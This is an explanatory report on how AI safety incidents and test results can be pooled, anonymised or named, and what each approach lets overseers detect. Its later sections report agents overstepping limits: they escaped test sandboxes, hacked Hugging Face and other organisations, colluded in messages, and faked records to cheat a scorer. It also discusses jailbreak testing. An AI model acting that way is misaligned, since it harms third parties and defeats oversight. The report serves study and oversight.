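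The usual method draws the random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors less likely than small ones. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is the largest change one contributor could make to the total, divided by epsilon. A system that protects individual chatbot users needs very little noise when it counts them, because removing one user changes the count by only 1. Protecting a whole developer takes far more noise, because removing a developer could remove all of its users from the count.

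For the four developers with 60, 25, 10 and 5 cases, the intermediary might cap each contribution at 50. Larkspur's 60 becomes 50, and the total falls from 100 to 90. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 50. The published figure then has a 37% chance of being more than 50 away from 90, and about a one in 12 chance of being negative. Readers could not tell from it whether the developers' year was very bad or very good.

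Lowering the cap would reduce the noise, but it would also hide the company with the biggest problem. With a cap of 10, the noise has a scale of 10, but Larkspur's 60 cases count the same as Harrow's 10. Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise to a scale of 5 with the original cap, but a result could then be about 22,000 times as likely with Larkspur's data as without it, which is hardly any protection. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because ten yearly totals with ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one total with ε = 10.

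The same method works well for large groups. If 500 companies averaged 20 cases each, noise with a scale of 50 would typically change the total of 10,000 by about 0.5%.

Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two others. One turns a number into yes-or-no questions so that developers can use randomised response, in which each sometimes deliberately gives a false answer. Suppose five developers each have a three-quarters chance of answering "Did you have more than 20 cases?" truthfully. Nobody can be sure that any particular yes is true. But an analyst who corrects for the false answers will typically misjudge the number of true yeses by about two, a large error with only five developers. Magrefty's version aims to preserve more of the information.

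The other method groups companies with similar figures and publishes a summary of each group. It preserves the rough pattern, including that some companies have far higher losses than others. It would work poorly for the four developers because no other developer's count is close to Larkspur's 60. If Larkspur were grouped alone, the summary would reveal its figure. If it were grouped with Fenwick, which has a count of 25, the average would not represent either company.

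### Giving the names to the regulator

If an overseer may later need to know which company was responsible, it has to arrange for somebody to keep that information. In a calculation like SCRAM's, the companies unlock only the total, so there may be nobody who can identify the company afterwards.

Kolt and colleagues would anonymise some potentially damaging reports for other developers and outside experts, but would tell government bodies which developer each report came from. They would require those bodies to be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and do so impartially. Developers could also limit which parts of government receive particular details. If a developer found that its model could help design a dangerous virus, it might tell a biosecurity agency but not the department that handles consumer complaints.

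This is the simplest way to ensure somebody can act on a report. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments will need considerable time and talent to build these capabilities. An agency without enough specialists might receive Larkspur's full report and not realise it matters. A full set of named reports would also attract attackers as much as a pooled auditor's files do.

### Stable codes

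An intermediary can keep the same code name for each developer from year to year. If the 2026 and 2027 reports both show that Developer C's monitor failed, readers know that the company did not fix the underlying problem.

Several agencies can also use shared codes to avoid counting an incident twice. They could each calculate the code from the company's name and a secret key they share, so that New York and California both turn "Larkspur" into the same string of characters. If the code were calculated from the name alone, anyone could apply the formula to a list of known developers and see which name produced which code.

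If a developer keeps the same code in every public report, readers can combine clues across reports. They might narrow Developer C to three companies after the first report, two after the second and only Larkspur after the third. They could then identify Larkspur in the earlier reports too, including any it agreed to only because they were anonymous. The intermediary could instead give the regulator stable codes and change the public ones each year. It could still tell the public that one developer had the same failure twice, but with so few companies, even that may let a competitor identify the developer.

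### Demanding names after a warning sign

A scheme can also keep developers' names confidential unless something goes wrong. A law or contract might let a regulator demand the name of any developer whose monitoring lapses for more than 14 days, or that has the same failure twice. The US regulator of audit firms similarly publishes certain criticisms of a firm only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

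California's case against OpenAI produced a figure for one company, but the attorney general already knew which company to ask. A regulator that has seen only an anonymous total would have to question every developer or get the name from the intermediary.

The intermediary must therefore keep the names and be legally able to hand them over. If it has promised every developer permanent confidentiality, or deletes its records after publication, the regulator may be unable to get the names even when it has the power to demand them. One safeguard is to encrypt the names and split the key into three pieces, any two of which can open the file. The regulator, the auditor and a retired judge might each hold one. The regulator then couldn't look at the names on its own, and the auditor couldn't block disclosure if the judge agreed that the warning sign had appeared.

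Developers can plan around a published trigger. If the limit is 14 days, Larkspur has a strong incentive to report its 19-day lapse as two shorter ones. A secret trigger would be harder to avoid, but developers would not know what they were agreeing to and might report less. A trigger based on the total may also miss a serious problem at one developer if the others had few problems that year.

### Information escrows

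An information escrow holds a report unopened until a matching one arrives. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in *Information Escrows*, a 2012 law review article, with sexual harassment as a leading example. A victim may be afraid to be the only person accusing somebody powerful. An escrow lets the victim record the accusation now, on the understanding that nobody will act on it unless someone else accuses the same person.

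Employees of AI developers could use an escrow in much the same way. For example, an engineer at Larkspur suspects that managers deliberately switched off a monitor but does not want to lose their job over it. The engineer deposits a sealed report with the escrow. Four months later, a colleague deposits a report about the same monitor, and the escrow sends both to the regulator with Larkspur's name. Neither employee had to come forward alone, and the regulator has two accounts written separately.

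Developers could also deposit sealed reports of faults, which would open when two companies describe the same fault. Both companies would then learn that they share a problem, perhaps in software from the same supplier, without either having to admit to it alone.

The danger is that no matching report ever arrives. If only one engineer saw what happened, or only one developer has the fault, the report stays sealed however serious it is. The engineer may also assume that someone else is handling the matter and not report it any other way. An escrow could open certain reports immediately, such as those describing an imminent danger to life, but people who wanted a guarantee of secrecy might then avoid it.

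Somebody also has to decide what counts as a match. One employee might write that the log monitor was off in March, and another that agents had tampered with records in spring. If the escrow requires both reports to give the same date and system, it will miss the connection. With a looser rule, it might open two unrelated reports and expose people who were promised secrecy. A manager who suspected that an employee had made a deposit could file a fake report about the same monitor and wait to see whether the escrow opened. The escrow can discourage this by verifying each depositor's identity, but then it holds a list of everyone who has reported their employer.

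## What is lost when results are summarised across companies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It summarises two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems without revealing which company made which system. AISI intended it to illustrate general trends, not to compare models or developers.

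Before publishing its first Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The findings also inform its work with national security partners and other countries, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Unlike the public, British officials can therefore find out which developer's model produced a worrying result.

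Many of the report's charts show only the best result so far, so the line rises whenever a new model beats all earlier ones. For example, the best models completed less than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Charting the best result is a sensible way to track dangerous abilities, because one model that can break into computer networks is a danger even if 29 others can't.

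But the line can never fall, and it doesn't show how many developers are close to it. Suppose Larkspur's newest model completes 50% of the tasks and four other developers' models each complete 10%. The chart would look the same if all five models completed 50%.

The trend also depends on a handful of leading models, so it can change quickly. The report estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI could not tell whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

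AISI planned regular editions, but in early December 2026 its website still linked to the first. AISI has published newer results on narrower subjects. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

### Who can use the safeguard results

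The best result from any company is much less informative about safeguards than about abilities, because one company's strong safeguards don't protect anyone from a competitor's weak ones. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system and more than seven hours to defeat another, about 40 times as long.

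The two systems came out six months apart, and AISI presents the difference as progress. But AISI doesn't disclose in the report whether the same developer made both. If so, that company improved very quickly. Otherwise, some of the gap may be a lasting difference between two developers. A separate chart compares two recent models from different providers, and experts also took very different amounts of time to defeat them.

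AISI attributes the differences in resistance to attack mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, since better models won't automatically have better safeguards. However, a policymaker can't tell from the summary whether three of the 30 systems were easy to defeat or 25 were, or which company to inspect first.

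Customers learn that their choice of supplier matters a great deal, but not which supplier to choose. A publisher building a biology tutor on another company's model might pick the 10-minute system or the seven-hour one without knowing which. Naming the systems would not fully solve this problem, because AISI sometimes tests a version with different safeguards from the one on sale.

A rival that knows its own results can learn more than either of them. If Fenwick knows that AISI defeated its model in 10 minutes, it learns from the report that a system can last more than seven hours. It also gets a hint about how to improve, because the report credits extra layers of protection at several companies and mentions published methods from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Fenwick might suspect that one of those two made the seven-hour system, but the report does not confirm it.

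### Comparing five summaries

Suppose an auditor tests five developers and finds that an expert needs seven hours to defeat the safeguards at each of four of them and 10 minutes at the fifth. The table shows five ways to summarise these results and how two different changes would affect each summary.

| | First test | The weak developer catches up | Instead, a second developer falls to 10 minutes |
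|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 h 38 min | 7 h | 4 h 16 min |
| Median | 7 h | 7 h | 7 h |
| Best result | 7 h | 7 h | 7 h |
| Minimum | 10 min | 7 h | 10 min |
| Range | 10 min to 7 h | 7 h at all five | 10 min to 7 h |

The median and the best result never change, so a reader who saw only those would miss the weak developer, its recovery and the second developer's collapse.

The mean does change, but 5 hours 38 minutes doesn't describe any of the five developers. The mean would be the same if every developer's safeguards lasted exactly that long, which would be much safer than having one developer whose safeguards fail in 10 minutes.

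The minimum and the range both show when at least one developer has a serious problem. They are the better choices for reporting misuse risks, because an attacker can try several products and use the weakest. They don't show how many developers are weak, but the auditor could add a count, such as "one of five developers lasted less than an hour".

The minimum can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that is easy to jailbreak but knows little biology isn't much use to somebody trying to make a weapon. An auditor could report the minimum only among models with dangerous abilities, though that might leave so few companies that readers could guess which one the minimum came from.

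### When every company improves and the total gets worse

Totals can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose an agency divides the number of times Larkspur's and Fenwick's agents exceed their permissions by the number of tasks the agents carry out. Its figures are accurate, and both companies count in the same way.

| | Tasks in 2026 | Incidents in 2026 | Rate per million | Tasks in 2027 | Incidents in 2027 | Rate per million |
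|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 90 million | 900 | 10 | 50 million | 400 | 8 |
| Fenwick | 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 50 million | 4,000 | 80 |
| Both | 100 million | 1,900 | 19 | 100 million | 4,400 | 44 |

Both companies reduce their rate by 20%, but the combined rate more than doubles. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. The combined rate rises because much of the work moves from Larkspur to Fenwick, whose agents are still ten times as likely as Larkspur's to exceed their permissions.

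The combined rate is accurate. There were more incidents in 2027, and the fact that both companies had improved doesn't lessen the harm to the people affected. But a regulator that saw only the combined rate might conclude that safety practices were getting worse everywhere and impose new rules on both companies, when it would do better to concentrate on Fenwick.

The reverse is more worrying for an overseer. If the 2026 and 2027 figures were swapped, both companies' rates would rise by 25% while the combined rate fell by more than half. An agency could publish a falling combined rate every year while every developer became less careful, as long as customers kept moving to the safer ones.

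An agency can correct for this by holding each company's share of the work constant. If Larkspur had still done 90% of the tasks in 2027, the combined rate would have been 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80, or 15.2 per million. That is 20% below the previous year's rate of 19, the same fall as at each company. The agency can publish the corrected rate without naming the companies, but to calculate it, the agency needs each company's incidents and exposure. California's incident reports would not be enough, because they need not include exposure.

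### Why a summary cannot be more useful than the data

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that calculating from information, deleting parts of it or randomly altering it can never make it more useful to a decision maker. This is true whatever the decision maker wants and whatever they believed beforehand.

Company data is at least as useful as a summary of it for any decision, because anyone who has the data can calculate the summary and act on that alone. They may also be able to make a better decision by using the full data. Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder to prove. If one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, then someone could produce the second by processing the first.

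Suppose a school wants to buy a chatbot from one of the five developers in the earlier example. A product with strong safeguards is worth 10 to the school, one with weak safeguards is worth -30, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the auditor publishes the names, the school avoids the weak developer and gains 10. If the auditor publishes only that four of the five are strong, the school has to choose at random. It has a four in five chance of gaining 10 and a one in five chance of losing 30, so on average it gains 2.

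If the school would instead lose 50 from a weak product, it would lose 2 on average by choosing at random. It would therefore buy nothing, even though four of the five products would have benefited it.

Some decisions can be made without knowing the developers' names. A legislator deciding whether to require minimum safeguards may need to know only that one developer in five is weak. For that decision, the summary is as useful as the full results. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, which rules out only the summary being more useful.

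The result assumes that the reader can handle all the data without effort. A busy minister will probably get more from two pages than from 10,000 log entries, but that is a reason to add a summary to the published data rather than replace it. The result also covers only the information's value to the decision-maker, not the harm if an attacker reads the same data.

A better argument for anonymity is that developers may refuse to take part in a named audit, in which case the only alternative to a summary is no results at all.

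With no audit, the school might think each developer was as likely to be weak as strong, so it would buy nothing and gain 0. The anonymous summary is worth 2 to the school, and the named results are worth 10. If the anonymous audit is certain to go ahead, the school should prefer a named audit only if the chance of it happening is more than one in five. Other numbers would give a different threshold, but the argument always depends on how many companies would refuse to be named.

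The evidence is mixed on whether results have to be anonymised to be published. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* published results that AISI had previously kept mostly within government and the companies. But AISI's website also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities that names the model and its developer, so companies don't always insist on anonymity. They may object more to being named when a test shows that their safeguards failed in 10 minutes than when it shows that their model completed a difficult simulated attack, because the attack also demonstrates the model's skill.

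The reply is also weaker for products on public sale, because outsiders can buy access and test them without the developer's help. It is strongest for unreleased models and internal records, which an auditor can't see without the developer's permission.

### What goes missing before the calculation

Even a perfect summary can mislead if the information behind it is incomplete, most obviously when companies don't take part. If the weak developer in the invented audit withdrew, the mean would rise from 5 hours 38 minutes to seven hours and the minimum from 10 minutes to seven hours, although no developer's safeguards had changed. The minimum is the most useful figure for finding weak safeguards, but it is also the one a company can most easily distort by withdrawing.

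An auditor that discloses the withdrawal can at least show how much is unknown. With four results of seven hours and a fifth missing, the mean for all five could be as low as 5.6 hours, and the lowest result could be anywhere from zero to seven hours.

Companies also decline to take part for reasons other than embarrassment. AISI's tests are voluntary, and in September 2026 they did not cover several important models. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

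Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

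AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, for instance. The missing models also weren't necessarily less safe, since the US government had its own reasons for delaying them. But a chart of the best results so far is particularly vulnerable to such gaps, because the line flattens if the strongest models are missing, and readers may think progress has slowed.

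Readers can also lose context. If Larkspur redacts the length of its 19-day monitoring lapse, the auditor can only count it as one lapse, the same as another company's 10-minute lapse. Auditors also withhold context for good reasons. AISI left out details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for readers to judge how difficult those tests were.

The tests themselves also differ. AISI often couldn't fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task) and didn't always build custom tools to help them perform at their best, so it warned that it might be underestimating what they could do. If it had better access to one developer's models than another's, some of the difference between the models' scores would be due to the difference in access.

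For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. An improved version can then appear on the chart months too early, making later progress look slower than it was. AISI acknowledged this, but readers can't correct for it without knowing which models it affected.

### Codes and names

Earlier tests tried to publish more detail without identifying developers. In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, looked for faults in models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) explained that the organisers planned to give the companies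 the data first and publish a full report later.

The public knew which developers had taken part, but the data did not label the models' answers by company. The organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, acknowledged that this made the results harder to analyse. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with additional layers of protection. A reader who found a harmful answer could not tell whether it came from a badly protected product or from one of the research models.

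AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, used code names for the models in its first published tests in May 2024. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), it had tested five public models in April and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and two could complete short tasks as agents, such as simple software engineering problems.

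If results were published under code names, a reader could see whether the model that did best on chemistry questions also had the weakest safeguards. But if that model was listed only as "Green", a customer still couldn't avoid it without knowing who made it.

Named comparisons solve that problem. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. AISI had measured something similar in hours of expert effort, but the publisher of the biology tutor could use FAR.AI's results to choose a supplier because they name the models.

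The drawback of naming weak developers is that attackers can use the names too. An auditor could reduce this danger by telling those developers privately and giving them time to improve before it published the names. Keeping the names secret permanently offers less protection than it may seem to, because attackers can also test public models themselves.

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers far more than safeguards, grading nine named companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

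Averages hide information even when companies are named. Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its preparations against existential risks from AI. The overall grade would mislead someone who cares mainly about the second. The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades for each area, so readers can check them. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from broad agreement or from some reviewers giving an A and others an F.

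The index also relies mainly on public information and companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute can't verify the companies' claims, and it acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish them. AISI's anonymous report draws on direct tests, including some of models that were not yet public. Readers who want to compare companies therefore have to choose between named grades based largely on what the companies disclose and much better measurements that are anonymous.

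The index does have a big advantage in that it can grade companies that refuse to cooperate. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Those four companies also had the four lowest scores. The five that answered averaged 1.83, the four that didn't averaged 0.58, and all nine averaged 1.27. An anonymous average of only the companies that answered would have overstated the nine-company average by more than 40%. Some of the gap exists because refusing lowers a company's score, since answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers more evidence to credit. But one indicator can't account for most of a difference that large. A pooled auditor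 that needed companies' permission would have had no scores for the bottom four.

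## Whether pooled data can reveal one developer's failure

To find one developer's failure in pooled data, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, identify the developer, and show that the developer's conduct was the cause. A combined total can be enough to notice a problem. Identifying the developer requires separate figures for each company and someone who knows which company each figure belongs to. Showing the cause requires evidence from inside the company, such as logs and design documents.

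### One developer out of five

Suppose Larkspur, Fenwick, Harrow, Osier and a fifth invented developer, Bramble, each average 4 reportable incidents a year. The number varies by chance, so a year with 6 wouldn't mean that anything had changed. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents when the average is λ is then:

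P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total for all five developers is a Poisson count with an average of 20.

Larkspur then rushes out a new agent and its average triples to 12, which raises the average total to 28. An agency that receives only the total might decide to investigate whenever the total is 29 or more. If no developer has changed, the chance of this is 3.4%, or one false alarm about every 29 years. With an average of 28, the chance is 45%, so the agency will miss the change more often than not. When it does catch the change, it won't know which of the five companies to question.

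An agency that has each company's count can set a separate alarm for each of the five, triggered when a count reaches 10. A developer that averages 4 has a 0.81% chance of reaching 10. All five stay below 10 with probability 0.9919⁵, or 96%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 4%. Larkspur, now averaging 12, has a 76% chance of triggering its alarm, and the agency would know which company's count triggered it.

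The separate alarms work better because one developer's count varies less by chance than the pooled count, which makes a change easier to detect. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures how far it typically strays from its average, is the square root of the average. Larkspur's 8 extra incidents are four standard deviations for Larkspur alone, but only 1.8 for the group.

A normal-looking total is also only weak evidence that no developer's rate has tripled. Suppose the agency initially sees a 10% chance that one developer's rate has tripled. That chance falls only to 6% if the total stays below 29, but to less than 3% if all five separate counts stay below 10.

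A report can reveal that one developer has failed without naming it. A list of coded counts, with 13 next to "Developer C", would set off the alarm just as well as a list with names, and the name could then be released under a rule for demanding names after a warning sign. An auditor that has promised to publish only the total could also run a separate alarm on each developer's count before adding up the counts.

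### Larger groups, rarer incidents and offsetting changes

The table shows how both methods perform when one developer's rate triples. The percentages in brackets are false alarm rates.

| | Alarm on the total | Chance of catching the change | Separate alarms | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers averaging 4 incidents | 29 or more (3.4%) | 45% | 10 or more (4.0%) | 76% |
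| 10 developers averaging 4 | 53 or more (2.8%) | 25% | 11 or more (2.8%) | 65% |
| 20 developers averaging 4 | 97 or more (3.6%) | 18% | 12 or more (1.8%) | 54% |
| 5 developers averaging 0.5 | 6 or more (4.2%) | 14% | 4 or more (0.9%) | 7% |
| 5 developers averaging 4, and Fenwick improves to 1 | 29 or more (3.4%) | 24% | 10 or more (4.0%) | 76% |

Adding developers makes the total much less useful for detecting one developer's failure. It also makes the separate alarms somewhat less useful, because more companies can raise a false alarm and the agency has to set a higher limit to compensate. A larger group therefore gives each company more anonymity but makes its failures harder to detect.

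When incidents are rare, neither method works. Lowering the limit for the separate alarms from 4 to 3 would catch the change 19% of the time, but with a 7% false alarm rate. At 0.5 incidents a year, an agency would need eight years of data to do as well as it did with one year of data at 4 incidents a year, and Larkspur would have replaced the agent long before then. California's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that its yearly summary will probably resemble this case. For events this rare, an overseer does better to investigate each one than to wait for a trend.

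In the last row, Fenwick's improvement cancels part of Larkspur's decline. If Harrow also improved to 1, the total would average 22 and the alarm would sound only 9% of the time, even though Larkspur would be just as dangerous as before. The separate alarm for Larkspur would be unaffected.

### What the alarms take for granted

An agency can use these alarms only if it knows what is normal. *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series* (Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for monitoring many streams of data at once. The method tests each stream separately and bases the alarm on the largest result, much like the separate alarms for the five developers. It requires an initial period in which the averages are known to have been stable.

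AI developers may never have such a period, because their models and the amount of use change quickly. One year of data is also a poor guide to the average. A developer with a true average of 4 incidents a year has about a one in five chance of recording at most 1 or at least 7 in any given year. If the five companies are similar, pooling their data gives a much better estimate of the normal rate than any one company's data, and the agency can then compare each company with that rate.

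Incidents also tend to cluster, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. Suppose each underlying failure produces two reportable incidents, but every developer still averages 4 incidents. The false alarm rate rises from 3.4% to 8% for the total and from 4% to 24% for the separate alarms, because a company now needs only five failures in a year, instead of ten, to reach its limit. The agency would have to raise the limits, and it would then miss more real changes. Counting underlying failures would avoid the problem, but someone would have to investigate which incidents came from the same failure.

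Gösmann and colleagues also distinguish two ways of setting an alarm. Factory monitoring traditionally aimed to catch changes quickly and accepted regular false alarms. When a false alarm is expensive, as when an investor would have to restructure a large portfolio, it makes more sense to limit the chance of ever having one. An overseer who would only phone Larkspur after an alarm can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms, but one who would publish Larkspur's name should be much more cautious.

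### Faults that several developers share

The total is better at revealing a problem when every developer gets worse at once. Suppose a flaw in software that all five developers use raises each one's average from 4 incidents to 6. The total then averages 30 and reaches 29 about 60% of the time. Each developer has only an 8% chance of reaching 10, and there is a 35% chance that at least one of them will. Each might dismiss its own 6 or 7 incidents as bad luck, but a total of 30 suggests that something has changed.

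But a total of 30 could also mean that four developers are the same as before and the fifth now averages 14. An agency with separate counts can tell these two cases apart more easily, and it can still add the counts to get the total. If it investigates whenever any developer reaches 11 or the total reaches 30, its false alarm rate is at most 3.6%. It then has at least a 65% chance of catching the tripling at Larkspur and at least a 52% chance of catching the shared flaw. Pooling helps because it collects the counts in one place, and an agency gets the same benefit if it keeps them separate.

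Anthropic and Meta shared a fault in 2026. Both had hired Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests, and a configuration error in its testing environment gave models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Irregular said Meta's incident came from the "exact same" issue.

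OpenAI's named disclosure of a different fault, rather than any pooled total, led Anthropic to find this one. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, found the three incidents the next day, and published them on 30 July, along with Irregular's name. Meta announced its incident on 5 August. An anonymous yearly total would have reached Anthropic months later and given it much less idea where to look.

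An intermediary with both Anthropic's and Meta's reports could have linked the two incidents if the reports had named the supplier, Irregular. It could then have warned Irregular's other customers without naming either company. A published count of two incidents in a category such as "unauthorised access" would not have shown that they involved the same supplier.

### Faults too rare for one company to recognise

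A company may see a fault so seldom that each case looks like an isolated accident. Suppose a bug makes agents delete their own backups an average of 0.6 times a year at each of five developers. Engineers who see it once blame the agent's instructions, and they recognise a pattern only after three cases. Each developer has a 2.3% chance of seeing at least three cases in a year, and there is an 11% chance that any of the five will. An intermediary that reads all five companies' reports will see an average of three cases a year and has a 58% chance of seeing at least three.

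Somebody has to read the descriptions to get this benefit. If the intermediary only adds the deletions to a general total for incidents involving agents, three more cases won't stand out from ordinary variation. Developers could share detailed reports under code names through a trusted third party, which would preserve the pattern without revealing whose backups were lost.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that had done only 10,000 similar runs would have an 81% chance of finding nothing. Five such developers that pooled their records would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one incident. These estimates are rough because the risk depends heavily on the test and on whether the environment has been set up properly.

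A company can also miss incidents that are in its own records. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts, but the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. This led it to a fourth incident, from January, before METR had read anything.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that should have been isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew the attack was outside their task. They seem to have mainly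 wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said an AI agent was responsible, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later.

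However, an overseer can't count on victims to notice a failure. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything. A developer's silence is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. KQED pointed out in July that Meta and several other developers might have had similar failures without revealing them, and Meta disclosed one about two weeks later.

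Whether a yearly total would have shown the attack depends on how the agency counted it. If a group averages 20 incidents a year, counting the whole attack as one incident would raise an average year's total to 21. A total of 21 or more occurs in 44% of ordinary years, so nobody would have reason to investigate. Counting each agent in the attack separately would give a total of about 720. Readers would notice that, but they might think there had been hundreds of unrelated incidents.

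According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to California that it had 80-odd losses of control, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If all of those cases had counted in one year, the pooled total would have been over 100, enough to trigger even a crude alarm. But the total still wouldn't have shown whether one developer had 80 incidents or five developers had 20 each.

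### Whether California's definition covers it

All of this assumes that the total would include the attack. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so SB 53 could cover it only under the clause on models that deceive their developer.

Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, but all were small, easily spotted tests. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. California could argue that a program OpenAI uses to check its agents is part of the company's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from hiding from the company.

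KQED reads the law's exception for tests as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena limit the exception to tests designed to provoke the behaviour in question. Their reading seems better, since otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during testing. Even on that reading, the attack would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the state may well have been right that it fell below the reporting threshold.

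The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's first summary could therefore report no critical safety incidents for a year in which models from three developers broke into other organisations' systems. Better statistical methods could not correct this, because the incidents would never have entered the data.

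### Showing that the developer was at fault

Even a count attributed to a named developer can't show why incidents happened. If Larkspur's count triples, its agents may have become more reckless, its customers may be giving them harder tasks, or a new monitor may be catching incidents the old one missed, in which case the higher count is a sign of improvement.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups: system factors, such as the agent's training data and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools available; and cognitive errors the agent makes, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell which of these mattered, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. A yearly total contains none of this,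 and public databases of AI incidents usually lack it too.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They found that the test had contributed to the attack. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at the same time.

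OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The agreed scope left out the questions that bear most directly on whether OpenAI was at fault: how well its safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May. According to Mission Local, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

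There was also so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Instances of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's root causes could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

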